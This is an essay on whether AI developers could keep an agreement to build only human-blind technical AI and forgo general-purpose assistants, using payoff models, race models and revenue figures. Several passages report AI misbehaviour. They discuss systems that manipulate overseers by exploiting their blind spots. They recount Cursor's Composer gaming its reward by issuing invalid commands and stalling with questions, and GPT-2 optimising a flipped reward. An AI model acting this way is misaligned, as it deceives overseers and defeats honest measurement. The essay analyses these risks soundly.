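# Defection incentives when AI developers agree to forgo general-purpose assistants

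## What developers would give up, and why

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems that work only on science, engineering and mathematics and learn as little as possible about people. A company that accepted this limit would have to stay out of the large market for general-purpose assistants. If several companies or states agreed to the limit, each would have a reason to break the agreement and take the customers the others had given up. Whether the agreement could hold depends on how strong that reason is and what the other parties can do about defection.

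### Human models, and AI without them

A human model is what an AI system has learned about how people think, feel, decide and react. Large language models acquire one as a by-product of learning to predict text that people wrote, because it is hard to predict how an argument or an apology continues without some grasp of how people argue and apologise.

Some researchers build models of humans on purpose. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, present Centaur, a system that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), they started with Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on records of more than 10 million trials by about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks. Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised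 models psychologists had written for each task. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur captures behaviour but leaves out the cognition behind it. This objection is serious in cognitive science but matters less for safety, since anyone who wants to steer people can do a lot with accurate predictions, even without a theory of why people behave as they do.

Developers would train human-blind technical AI only on science, engineering and mathematics, allow it to work only in those fields, and give it as little of a model of humans as possible. The closest existing examples are systems for a single domain, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 experimentally determined structures, then used it to publish predictions for some 200 million proteins. Demis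 Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, says in a conversation introduced by McDowell (2026) that three million researchers use it. The proposed AI would be much broader than AlphaFold, able to work on technical problems in general.

A general-purpose assistant, by contrast, is a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people use directly by making requests in ordinary language on almost any subject. The term is narrower than "general-purpose AI", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies to any system that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. A company could own general-purpose AI without ever selling an assistant, so an agreement that forbids assistants restricts less than one that forbids general-purpose AI.

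### The case for leaving people out

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, set out the reasons in 2019, including the danger of manipulation. They argued that a system with an accurate model of people differs very little from one that uses the model to manipulate them, so a bug or a badly chosen goal could be enough to produce the manipulative one. Knowledge of psychology lets a system predict which mistakes its overseers will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react to what it does. A system that knows only chemistry would have to learn psychology before it could do this.

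Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern, however, was that human models make audits less reliable. Suppose a city wants an AI system to design its transit network. The developers test the system on invented cities and like its designs. If the system knows little about people, this is decent evidence that the designs are good, because the system could not have aimed for designs that merely look good. If it has learned what people approve of, the developers can less easily tell whether the designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of studying the subject, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of what the student knows. Leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem. Developers who keep fixing the system until its designs look right are also selecting for designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought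 this pressure was weaker.

Programming errors are another concern. Accidentally reversing a system's goal would do less harm if the goal concerned puzzles than if it concerned human preferences. OpenAI has described a small accident of this type. While its researchers were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. The raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English, while the researchers slept. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried, more speculatively, that a detailed enough model of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally, and that modelling people might make a system more like an agent with aims of its own, though they expected this second effect to be small.

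Later work only partly supports the link between human models and manipulation. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes language models trained to imitate human psychology, including deference to authority and the urge to return favours. It warns, without measuring the effect, that a model that simulates these mechanisms faithfully is more capable of social engineering, and it advises against using such a model in negotiation or political messaging.

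In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which a persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. Depending on the condition, the persuader either could see what the target knew and valued or had to find out by asking. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant information and the persuader had to ask, OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. With human targets, o3 beat the human persuaders, most clearly when it could see what the target knew and valued. So a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states, probably through rhetoric.

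This result suggests that removing one skill, explicit reasoning about minds, may not be enough to make a model safe. It is weaker evidence against human-blind technical AI, because o3 was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and could have learned its rhetoric from that. If anything, the result favours a stricter version of the proposal, which keeps as much human text as possible out of the training data.

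### STEM AI and two kinds of competitiveness

The best-known concrete version comes from Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, written when he was a research fellow at MIRI. He called it "STEM AI", after the usual abbreviation for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers train a model purely on abstract technical problems. They also use transparency tools, meaning methods for inspecting what goes on inside a neural network, to make sure that the model is not thinking about anything outside that sandbox. (Whether anyone can show this of a real model is a hard problem of its own.)

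Hubinger did not claim that the design guaranteed safety. He thought that the best solvers of technical problems would, in the limit, probably develop goals that put them in conflict with humans. A model that considers only permitted subjects could also build a second model that considers forbidden ones. He hoped that avoiding human modelling would make such failures easier to prevent.

He also distinguished two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. If a proposal falls short on training, members of the agreement spend more to get the same technical ability, though better methods or a subsidy might close the gap. If it falls short on performance, members have nothing to offer a customer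 who wants an assistant, and research can't fix that because the proposal rules the product out.

Hubinger left the question of training open because it depended on how hard technical problems would be for machine learning compared with language. He called performance one of the biggest obstacles, but he thought purely technical work such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. If he is right, members would be giving up less than it first appears.

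Developers would lose more than revenue, because many of them hope to use AI to make the next generation of AI safe. Hubinger pointed out that STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that cannot do this. Its safety depends on not modeling humans, but aligning an AI system with humans requires modeling them. STEM AI might therefore produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without improving our understanding of how to control it.

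### The objections, and what Garrabrant and Shah made of them

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher later at DeepMind, replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that avoiding human models necessarily makes a system perform much worse. He argued that an AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. An instruction to prefer low-impact plans supplies only a few bits. In his view, the most useful systems obtain many bits and interpret them correctly, which means they already understand people well.

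Shah concluded that the idea was probably feasible technically but not strategically, since somebody else would build the more useful system. He allowed two exceptions: a single developer so far ahead that it could decide for everybody, and very strong global coordination. He set the second aside because he guessed that Kumar and Garrabrant did not have it in mind. An agreement among developers is an attempt at such coordination, so to meet his objection it must keep anyone else from building the more useful system.

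Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded part of this. They acknowledged that the designer of a transit network needs to know something about the people it serves, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. One reader added that reducing the total amount of human modelling might leave some that is implicit and hard to find, which could be worse than an explicit human model. Another mocked the idea of closeness by asking whether a police department should refuse to predict which crimes its detectives will solve because such a program is close to one that plans the perfect crime.

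In a long discussion with Shah in February 2021, Garrabrant argued mainly that an overseer cannot tell whether a system that models people is manipulating them, rather than that such a system will slide into manipulation. He thought researchers might, with perhaps 20 years of effort, learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a very capable system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that does it to manipulate them. It is therefore easier to forbid all thinking about people than to permit some of it. Shah was more optimistic about oversight but agreed that it gets harder as the permitted task gets closer to manipulation.

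The conversation also raised a problem with many safety methods that Shah said he had not appreciated beforehand. These methods have people judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself, and those judgements teach the system about people. Shah suggested that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system tenfold (a number he said he had made up), but add only 1% in a sales system, which would already have so much. A developer of human-blind technical AI would therefore have to choose between supervising the system's reasoning closely and keeping it ignorant of people.

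Garrabrant and Shah still disagreed at the end. Garrabrant thought it plausible enough to deserve attention that a system could do advanced science without modelling humans, that it would be safer, and that it would be enough to get the world through the dangerous period. Shah was somewhat more doubtful on each point. He accepted that such a system might carry less risk while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but he feared it more at much higher levels of intelligence, where a system seeking resources would have reason to study the humans who control them. As a complete plan, he rated the usual approach, with human oversight, more than a hundred times more likely to work. Still, he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, because he thought the task affects how much a system models people far more than the training method does.

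### Two companies and a promise

Suppose two companies, A and B, have equally good technology and both believe that AI with detailed human models is dangerous. They sign a restriction agreement under which each will build human-blind technical AI and neither will offer a general-purpose assistant. Both prefer this to a world in which both sell assistants. But if B complies, A can launch an assistant and have the market to itself. If B launches one, A loses the market and most of the safety it hoped to gain from the agreement, so it may still do better to launch its own. B can reason the same way, and both can end up selling assistants although neither wanted that outcome. This reasoning assumes that the gains from a breach outweigh the penalties, lost trust and added danger, which a payoff model has to estimate.

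A and B are members of the agreement. Company C never signed, so it is an outsider and can serve the customers A and B give up, even if both comply. If A launched an assistant, that would be defection, which means a member breaks the agreement, openly or secretly, to gain what the others forgo. Secretly training an assistant to launch later would also be defection.

Market demand influences even people who would have preferred a different course. Google sells an assistant, though Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has said that he would rather AI had stayed at a more scientific level, but that it had become too popular for that (Axios, *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, 2024). *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) also reports his wish that AI had remained in the laboratory longer, working on problems such as cancer.

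No agreement to forgo general-purpose assistants is known to exist, and the closest real events concern other commitments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the leading companies could have slowed down alone at any time, but that their proposals depend on acting together because they compete. On September 29 the White House published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) openly acknowledges that states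 would forgo some beneficial AI capabilities, but it is only a proposal.

Anyone who wants to design a restriction agreement, or to judge whether one would hold, has to answer roughly these questions:

1. How much does a member gain by defecting?
2. Does serving people also improve the models, so that a defector pulls ahead in science as well?
3. What happens to a company that holds back alone?
4. What should the rule restrict: training data, abilities, products or customers?
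5. How can members stop permitted technical tools from growing into assistants?
6. Can competitors lawfully make such an agreement?
7. How could an inspector establish that a model cannot model people?
8. How much work does it take to turn a scientific model into an assistant?
9. What can members do about suppliers outside the agreement?
10. What would members have to receive in order to stay?
11. How does the design compare with the moratorium on editing human embryos, where the people holding back were scientists?

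## Estimate what a defector gains

Suppose A and B have signed the restriction agreement. We can predict whether A will keep it by comparing what A earns by complying with what it earns by cheating, including after B finds out. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the numbers in the worked example below are invented, and race models and company accounts provide only indirect evidence.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

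The estimate starts with a single decision, in which A and B each choose whether to comply or to sell an assistant. A company's payoff is c if both comply, d if it alone sells, and n if both sell.

In a prisoner's dilemma, d is larger than c, and selling is also the better reply to a rival that sells. Both companies therefore sell, although both prefer c to n. In a stag hunt, c is larger than d, so A wants to comply as long as it is confident enough that B will.

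How confident A must be that B will comply depends on all the payoffs, including what a company gets if it complies while the other sells. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general rule that a company should cooperate if the expected value of cooperating exceeds that of defecting, given the probability that the other side cooperates. Suppose c = 22, d = 20, n = 18, and a company that complies alone gets 12. If p is the probability that B complies, A should comply when 22p + 12(1 − p) > 20p + 18(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.75. If d is 40 instead, defecting has the higher expected value for every p.

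Reassurance can be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition is one way to do this, because a company that expects to face its rival again has to worry about its reputation and about retaliation.

Which game A and B are in depends mostly on how much money an assistant earns when nobody else sells one, and on how much of the safety a single breach destroys. If one widely used system with a detailed human model brings back most of the danger, A loses most of what it wanted from the agreement by launching, and d is lower. If the danger grows with the number of such systems, A can launch and still keep much of the safety that B's restraint provides.

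Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make a similar distinction in *Racing to Ruin* for two firms developing a technology that could end both their profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A restriction agreement has features of both games.

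Company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who in January 2026 answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic has since written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone.

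These statements are weak evidence about the payoffs. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things, since it also gains when its rivals hold back and can make the statement without giving anything up. These leaders were also talking about the pace of development, and slowing down is a different sacrifice from giving up a product line for good.

### The condition for staying in

A real agreement runs for years, so A has to weigh a temporary gain against a lasting loss. Let c, d and n now be A's payoffs per quarter. A receives c while everybody complies, d while A cheats undetected, and n after the agreement has broken down. Let L be the detection lag in quarters and δ the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff a quarter from now. Assume the agreement ends permanently once B discovers the breach.

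If A complies forever, it gets c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). If A cheats, it gets d for L quarters and n from then on. This adds up to

[d(1 − δ^L) + n·δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when c ≥ d − δ^L(d − n). Provided that d is larger than n, this rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − n).

The top of the fraction is what A gains in each quarter of undetected cheating, and the bottom is how far A's payoff falls when B finds out. The left side shrinks as the detection lag grows or as A becomes less patient, which makes cheating more attractive.

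Meeting the condition means only that compliance can sustain itself once both companies expect it. If each company instead expects the other to sell an assistant, and selling is the better response, both will sell even when the condition is comfortably met.

### A worked example

Suppose each company earns 10 per quarter from technical work alone and values avoiding the harm that would occur if both sold assistants at S = 12 per quarter. Each company therefore gets c = 22 per quarter while both keep the agreement. While A cheats, it gets d = 40, which includes the value of any safety benefit that remains despite its breach. After the agreement breaks down, both companies sell assistants, compete for the same customers and get n = 18 each.

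The ratio is (40 − 22)/(40 − 18) = 18/22, or about 0.82. At δ = 0.97, a discount rate of roughly 13% a year, δ^L is 0.83 after six quarters and 0.81 after seven, so the agreement holds with a detection lag of six quarters but not seven. With a six-quarter lag, cheating is worth as much as a steady 21.7 per quarter, only slightly less than the 22 from complying.

The table changes one number at a time.

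| Case | c | d | n | Ratio | Longest lag survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 22 | 40 | 18 | 0.82 | 6 quarters |
| Avoided harm valued at 10 | 20 | 40 | 18 | 0.91 | 3 quarters |
| Avoided harm valued at 8 | 18 | 40 | 18 | 1.00 | none |
| More lucrative cheating | 22 | 60 | 18 | 0.90 | 3 quarters |
| Small lasting lead for the defector | 22 | 40 | 20 | 0.90 | 3 quarters |
| Larger lasting lead for the defector | 22 | 40 | 22 | 1.00 | none |
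| Less patient member (δ = 0.90) | 22 | 40 | 18 | 0.82 | 1 quarter |
| More patient member (δ = 0.99) | 22 | 40 | 18 | 0.82 | 19 quarters |

If S is 8 or less, c does not exceed n and no amount of patience helps, because A has nothing to lose from a breakdown. The same happens if a defector keeps a lead that raises its own n to 22, for instance because its early users have given it data that its rivals lack. A designer who estimates only the short-term gain from cheating, and not what the defector would lose from a breakdown, can therefore miss that the agreement will fail.

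Patience also matters a lot, and AI developers may have good reasons to be impatient. A company that thinks there is a sizeable chance each quarter that the industry will change beyond recognition should discount later payoffs accordingly. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is very rapid, development may resemble a game played once, which removes much of the incentive to cooperate.

The formula also overstates the agreement's stability because it assumes that B responds as soon as it discovers the breach. If B needs three more quarters to build its own assistant, A also receives d in those quarters, and the agreement in the base example survives a detection lag of only three quarters. For products, this response delay probably matters more than the detection lag, since nobody can sell an assistant to millions of people in secret. A can hide the training, but it then earns nothing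 extra until launch. Secrecy benefits A by letting it finish its product while B still has to start from scratch.

### Why a price cartel is a poor guide

Members of a price cartel earn more than they would in competition. If one undercuts the others and the cartel collapses, they all lose that extra profit, including the cheater. So the threat of a price war can deter cheating even if members care only about profit.

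In the worked example, each member earns 10 while complying and 18 after the agreement breaks down. Breakdown is worse than compliance only because each company values the avoided harm at 12. The threat to abandon the agreement may therefore not deter any member that doubts the danger. Such a member can leave openly instead of cheating in secret, in which case faster detection makes no difference.

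This makes S very important, but S is hard to estimate and companies have reasons to misstate it. S can be positive because the people who run a company care about harm to others, or because a disaster would end the company's own profits. Askell and colleagues think people in the industry do care, and they treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case. They also warn that treating companies as mere profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling. Still, a designer should worry about how S might change when a company gets a new chief executive or new owners.

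Whether the agreement holds depends mostly on the member least worried about the harm. If A values avoiding the harm at 12 and B values it at 7, B gets 17 by complying and 18 after a breakdown, so B leaves even though their average valuation is above the threshold of 8. A could prevent this by sharing some of its gain with B through a side payment.

Economists who study self-enforcing agreements have identified another difficulty when there are more than two members. In 1983, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues defined a stable cartel as one that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties in 1994. In his model, a self-enforcing treaty can attract many countries only when cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve separately.

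An extension of the invented example shows why. Suppose ten companies sign, each contributing 1.2 to the avoided harm of 12. If one leaves and the other nine continue, the leaver gives up only 1.2 and can sell an assistant to everybody. The nine could threaten to dissolve the agreement, but they get 20.8 each by continuing and 18 each by dissolving, so the leaver has little reason to believe them. The agreement is safer if a single breach destroys most of the benefit, because each member then loses far more by leaving. It is less safe if outsiders take over part of the forgone business (leakage), because this reduces what compliance achieves.

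### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

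More teams generally mean more danger. If the maximum capability is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, two teams take full precautions, but with five teams the chance of disaster is 60%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot relative to risk-taking, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity always reduces the risk.

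Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the chance of disaster rises from zero to one in three if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if each also knows the other's. Teams that know they are close in capability have the most to gain from skimping on safety.

The apparent conflict with the worked example, in which faster detection helps, comes from a difference in how information can be used. Members of a restriction agreement can use it to retaliate, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose once and have no agreement to enforce, so they can use it only to judge how close the race is. Under a sensible design, members would learn promptly whether the others are complying, but no more than necessary about how good each other's technical systems are.

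A newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), includes retaliation explicitly. Two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for a broad class of profit functions and a low enough ceiling on the risk, the firms can keep pace with safety research permanently if and only if each prefers doing so to racing the other. This condition means that c must be at least as large as n.

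They then add a hidden period, a fixed delay before a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. When the risk is low (c below n in the notation used here), restraint fails however short the delay. When it is intermediate (c between n and d), restraint holds up to some maximum delay, and when it is high (c above d), restraint holds at any delay. If the risk is constant once development gets ahead of safety, their condition rearranges into the same formula, with a discount rate that also reflects growth and the chance of disaster.

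In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cheating firm keeps its lead. If it develops at full speed, 1, while its rival matches the pace of safety, g, then after a hidden period of length L it is ahead by L(1 − g). The rival can never close this gap because it cannot go faster than full speed. A longer hidden period therefore weakens the agreement both by postponing retaliation and by raising the defector's payoff after breakdown. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators track their internal progress, so that the hidden period shrinks or disappears.

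In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, where stopping is irreversible, faster detection doesn't always help. Each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race endlessly. Better monitoring can then make immediate stopping unstable, because each firm loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. For a restriction agreement, this favours a fixed common start date over a sequence in which each company waits for the others to withdraw their assistants.

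All of these models assume that companies respond to payoffs roughly as the theory prescribes, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice in this game advances a company by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe choices always earn more in that round, but they raise the chance that the company loses everything at the end.

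The data did not support the preregistered hypothesis that behaviour would differ between levels of risk. Participants' own attitudes to risk did not explain their choices either. Their choices seemed to depend on how the pair began, what the opponent did and whether the player was falling behind. These findings were exploratory, and the risk in the game was private, whereas the danger from human models falls on everybody. But if company leaders behave similarly, persuading them that the danger is greater (a higher S) may achieve less than the formula implies, and showing them that they are not falling behind may achieve more.

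### Real revenue beside the example

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that consumers and businesses each contributed about half, after business revenue doubled in a quarter and consumer revenue grew by 20% (孙, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, 2026).

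The consumer half, about $5 billion a quarter, comes from subscriptions and advertising and is close to what a restriction agreement would forbid outright. 孙 reports 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million pay. Advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. A company that had this audience to itself could presumably earn a good deal more.

If OpenAI could keep all of its business revenue under the agreement, it would retain about half of its total revenue, close to the 10 out of 18 in the invented example. That estimate is probably optimistic, because business revenue includes assistants for office workers as well as the coding tool Codex and access for software developers. But the forbidden share is shrinking. Friar's growth rates imply that consumers brought in more than 60% of the previous quarter's revenue, or roughly $4.2 billion of $6.7 billion.

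The payoff model needs profit, not revenue. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the same quarter, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's view that the company remains far from profitable. The temptation to defect therefore lies mainly in expected future profits, which makes d even harder to estimate.

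Anthropic depends less on consumers. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and about $17 billion in the third quarter. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026) cautions against comparing Anthropic's revenue directly with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

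Much of Anthropic's business seems to come from programming. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the biggest driver of its growth. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the prospectus that business customers' employees who do not write code spend less than $75 a month each on average. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. These figures do not show exactly how much revenue comes from coding, or how much comes from science.

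A large coding business doesn't by itself reduce a company's incentive to defect, because a rich company can want another 18 per quarter as much as a poor one does. If A earns the same coding profit whether it complies, cheats or sees the agreement collapse, that profit adds equally to c, d and n, and the ratio (d − c)/(d − n) doesn't change.

Coding revenue lowers the temptation only if the agreement lets members keep business they would otherwise have to give up. Suppose 5 of the 18 a company earns after breakdown comes from coding that a stricter rule would ban, and it earns the same 5 from that coding while cheating. If the rule permits this work, c rises from 22 to 27 while d and n stay the same. The ratio falls to 0.59, and the agreement survives a lag of 17 quarters instead of six. The company also needs to value the avoided harm at only a little more than 3, rather than 8, to prefer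 compliance to breakdown.

However, today's coding agents take instructions in ordinary language and run on models that have learned a great deal about people. Rijo reports that in September 2026 Anthropic began merging its chat assistant with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, so the products are also becoming harder to separate. If permitting coding allows enough human modelling to reduce S by 5, c falls back to 22, which cancels the gain. Coding revenue would help only if developers built coding systems that know much less about people and that customers still want to buy.

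## Judge whether serving people also improves the models

Selling an assistant brings A data from users as well as money, and this data may improve A's models. If it makes them better at science and engineering, B falls behind in the one field it still works in. B's technical income would then shrink even while it complied, and A would keep a lead after the agreement broke down, which makes cheating harder to deter. If the data only makes A's models better at serving people, A still has a head start in assistants after a breakdown, but B keeps its position in technical work.

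### User data and revenue

The data flywheel is a loop in which users produce data that improves the product, which attracts more users. For an assistant, it works roughly like this:

1. People use the assistant. The developer records their conversations and reactions, such as a thumbs-down or a rephrased request.
2. The developer decides which reactions count as success or failure and turns them into a score, called a reward signal.
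3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely.
4. The developer tries the new version on a small number of users and releases it if the results look good.
5. The better product attracts more use, which supplies data for the next round.

Serving people also improves the models by bringing in revenue, which the developer spends on computing power to build better ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The 2026 figure is more than half of Anthropic's reported revenue for that quarter, though investors' money also pays for computing.

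A rule against training on conversations would stop the flywheel but leave the revenue loop running. Members can also replace lost revenue, for instance with a subsidy or with income from technical customers, whereas nobody can easily give them a billion conversations. (If somebody did, it would defeat the purpose of the agreement.)

### When data gives a lasting lead

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call the flywheel "data-enabled learning". *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020) models two firms that compete for the same customers in every period. A product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without user data and f(N) is the value the firm has added by learning from N earlier periods of sales. Beyond some threshold, more data adds nothing. The firm with the better offer wins all the customers in that period. Since winning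 also brings data, a firm may be willing to sell below cost.

Once both firms have learned all they can, the one with the higher total wins every period and earns the difference, D, between the two totals. These earnings are worth D/(1 − δ), where δ is again the discount factor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A has cheated long enough to reach the threshold, and its assistant is worth 14 a quarter to customers. B could enter with an assistant worth 10. If B's assistant can improve only to 14, B has to sell at a loss while it learns and then earns nothing, because it faces an equal competitor. So B stays out and A keeps its lead for good. But if B has a better learning method and would reach 16 after four quarters, catching up costs it at most 4 a quarter, or 16 in total. B then earns 2 a quarter, which is worth about 59 at the time of entry if δ = 0.97, so it enters and takes the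 market even though it started without data.

In this model, then, a head start in data lasts longest between equally capable firms, such as A and B. A weaker firm fares better in the real market, because customers differ and it usually keeps some of them. In a less technical article, *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright emphasise that the returns to data often diminish quickly, so a rival can get close with modest usage. For example, a smart thermostat soon learns when its owner likes the house warm, and Nest, which made the first one, now faces strong competition.

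Returns to additional data diminish more slowly where rare cases matter. A driver-assistance system might reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving. Reaching 99.99% takes far more data but is also worth far more, because lives depend on it. Scientific work probably has many rare cases that matter, but ordinary users of an assistant rarely supply them, and even more rarely supply the correct answers to them.

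It also matters whether a user's data improves the product for everyone or only for that user. Google Maps uses data from all drivers to predict traffic for everybody, which helps it win new customers. A thermostat's data helps only its owner, which discourages that owner from switching. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the conditions for winning are the same in both cases, but the winner earns more when it learns across users. Assistants learn in both ways. A stored memory of past conversations helps one person, while ratings can change the model that everybody uses, and only this learning across users could make the model better at chemistry.

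Data collected for one purpose may also be of little use for another. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. He said that Google had no data for this task despite its huge store of emails and calendar entries, because none of them recorded a software agent negotiating with a person. He had an obvious interest in believing this, and today's language models transfer skills between tasks much better than the software of that time did. Still, casual conversation has much less in common with materials science than email has with scheduling.

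### Products that learn from live use

Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI built in, has published unusually specific evidence that serving users can improve a model. Its Tab feature suggests edits while a programmer types. Cursor trained Tab on which suggestions programmers accepted, and needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Some of this improvement may come from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which makes the product more useful but doesn't mean the model writes better code.

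Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model, checks that it has not become worse on standard tests, and releases it. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, the improved version's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%.

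These gains are real but modest, and the test measured how users reacted, not whether the code was correct. Users may keep an edit that doesn't work because they haven't noticed the problem. Jackson and colleagues can already train Composer in simulated coding environments, but they say they also want live data because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. By this account, serving users mainly adds information about users, which is what a restriction agreement tries to keep out of the models.

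Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the rewards.

Developers of general-purpose assistants evidently expect user data to be valuable. OpenAI has long trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and it extended the storage period from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Anthropic said the data would help future models with coding, analysis, reasoning and safety.

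This announcement is the most direct claim by a developer that serving people improves technical ability, but it included no measurements. The change left out business customers and software developers who use the models through Anthropic's programming interface, so much of the most demanding technical work stayed outside this feedback loop.

### When users reward the wrong thing

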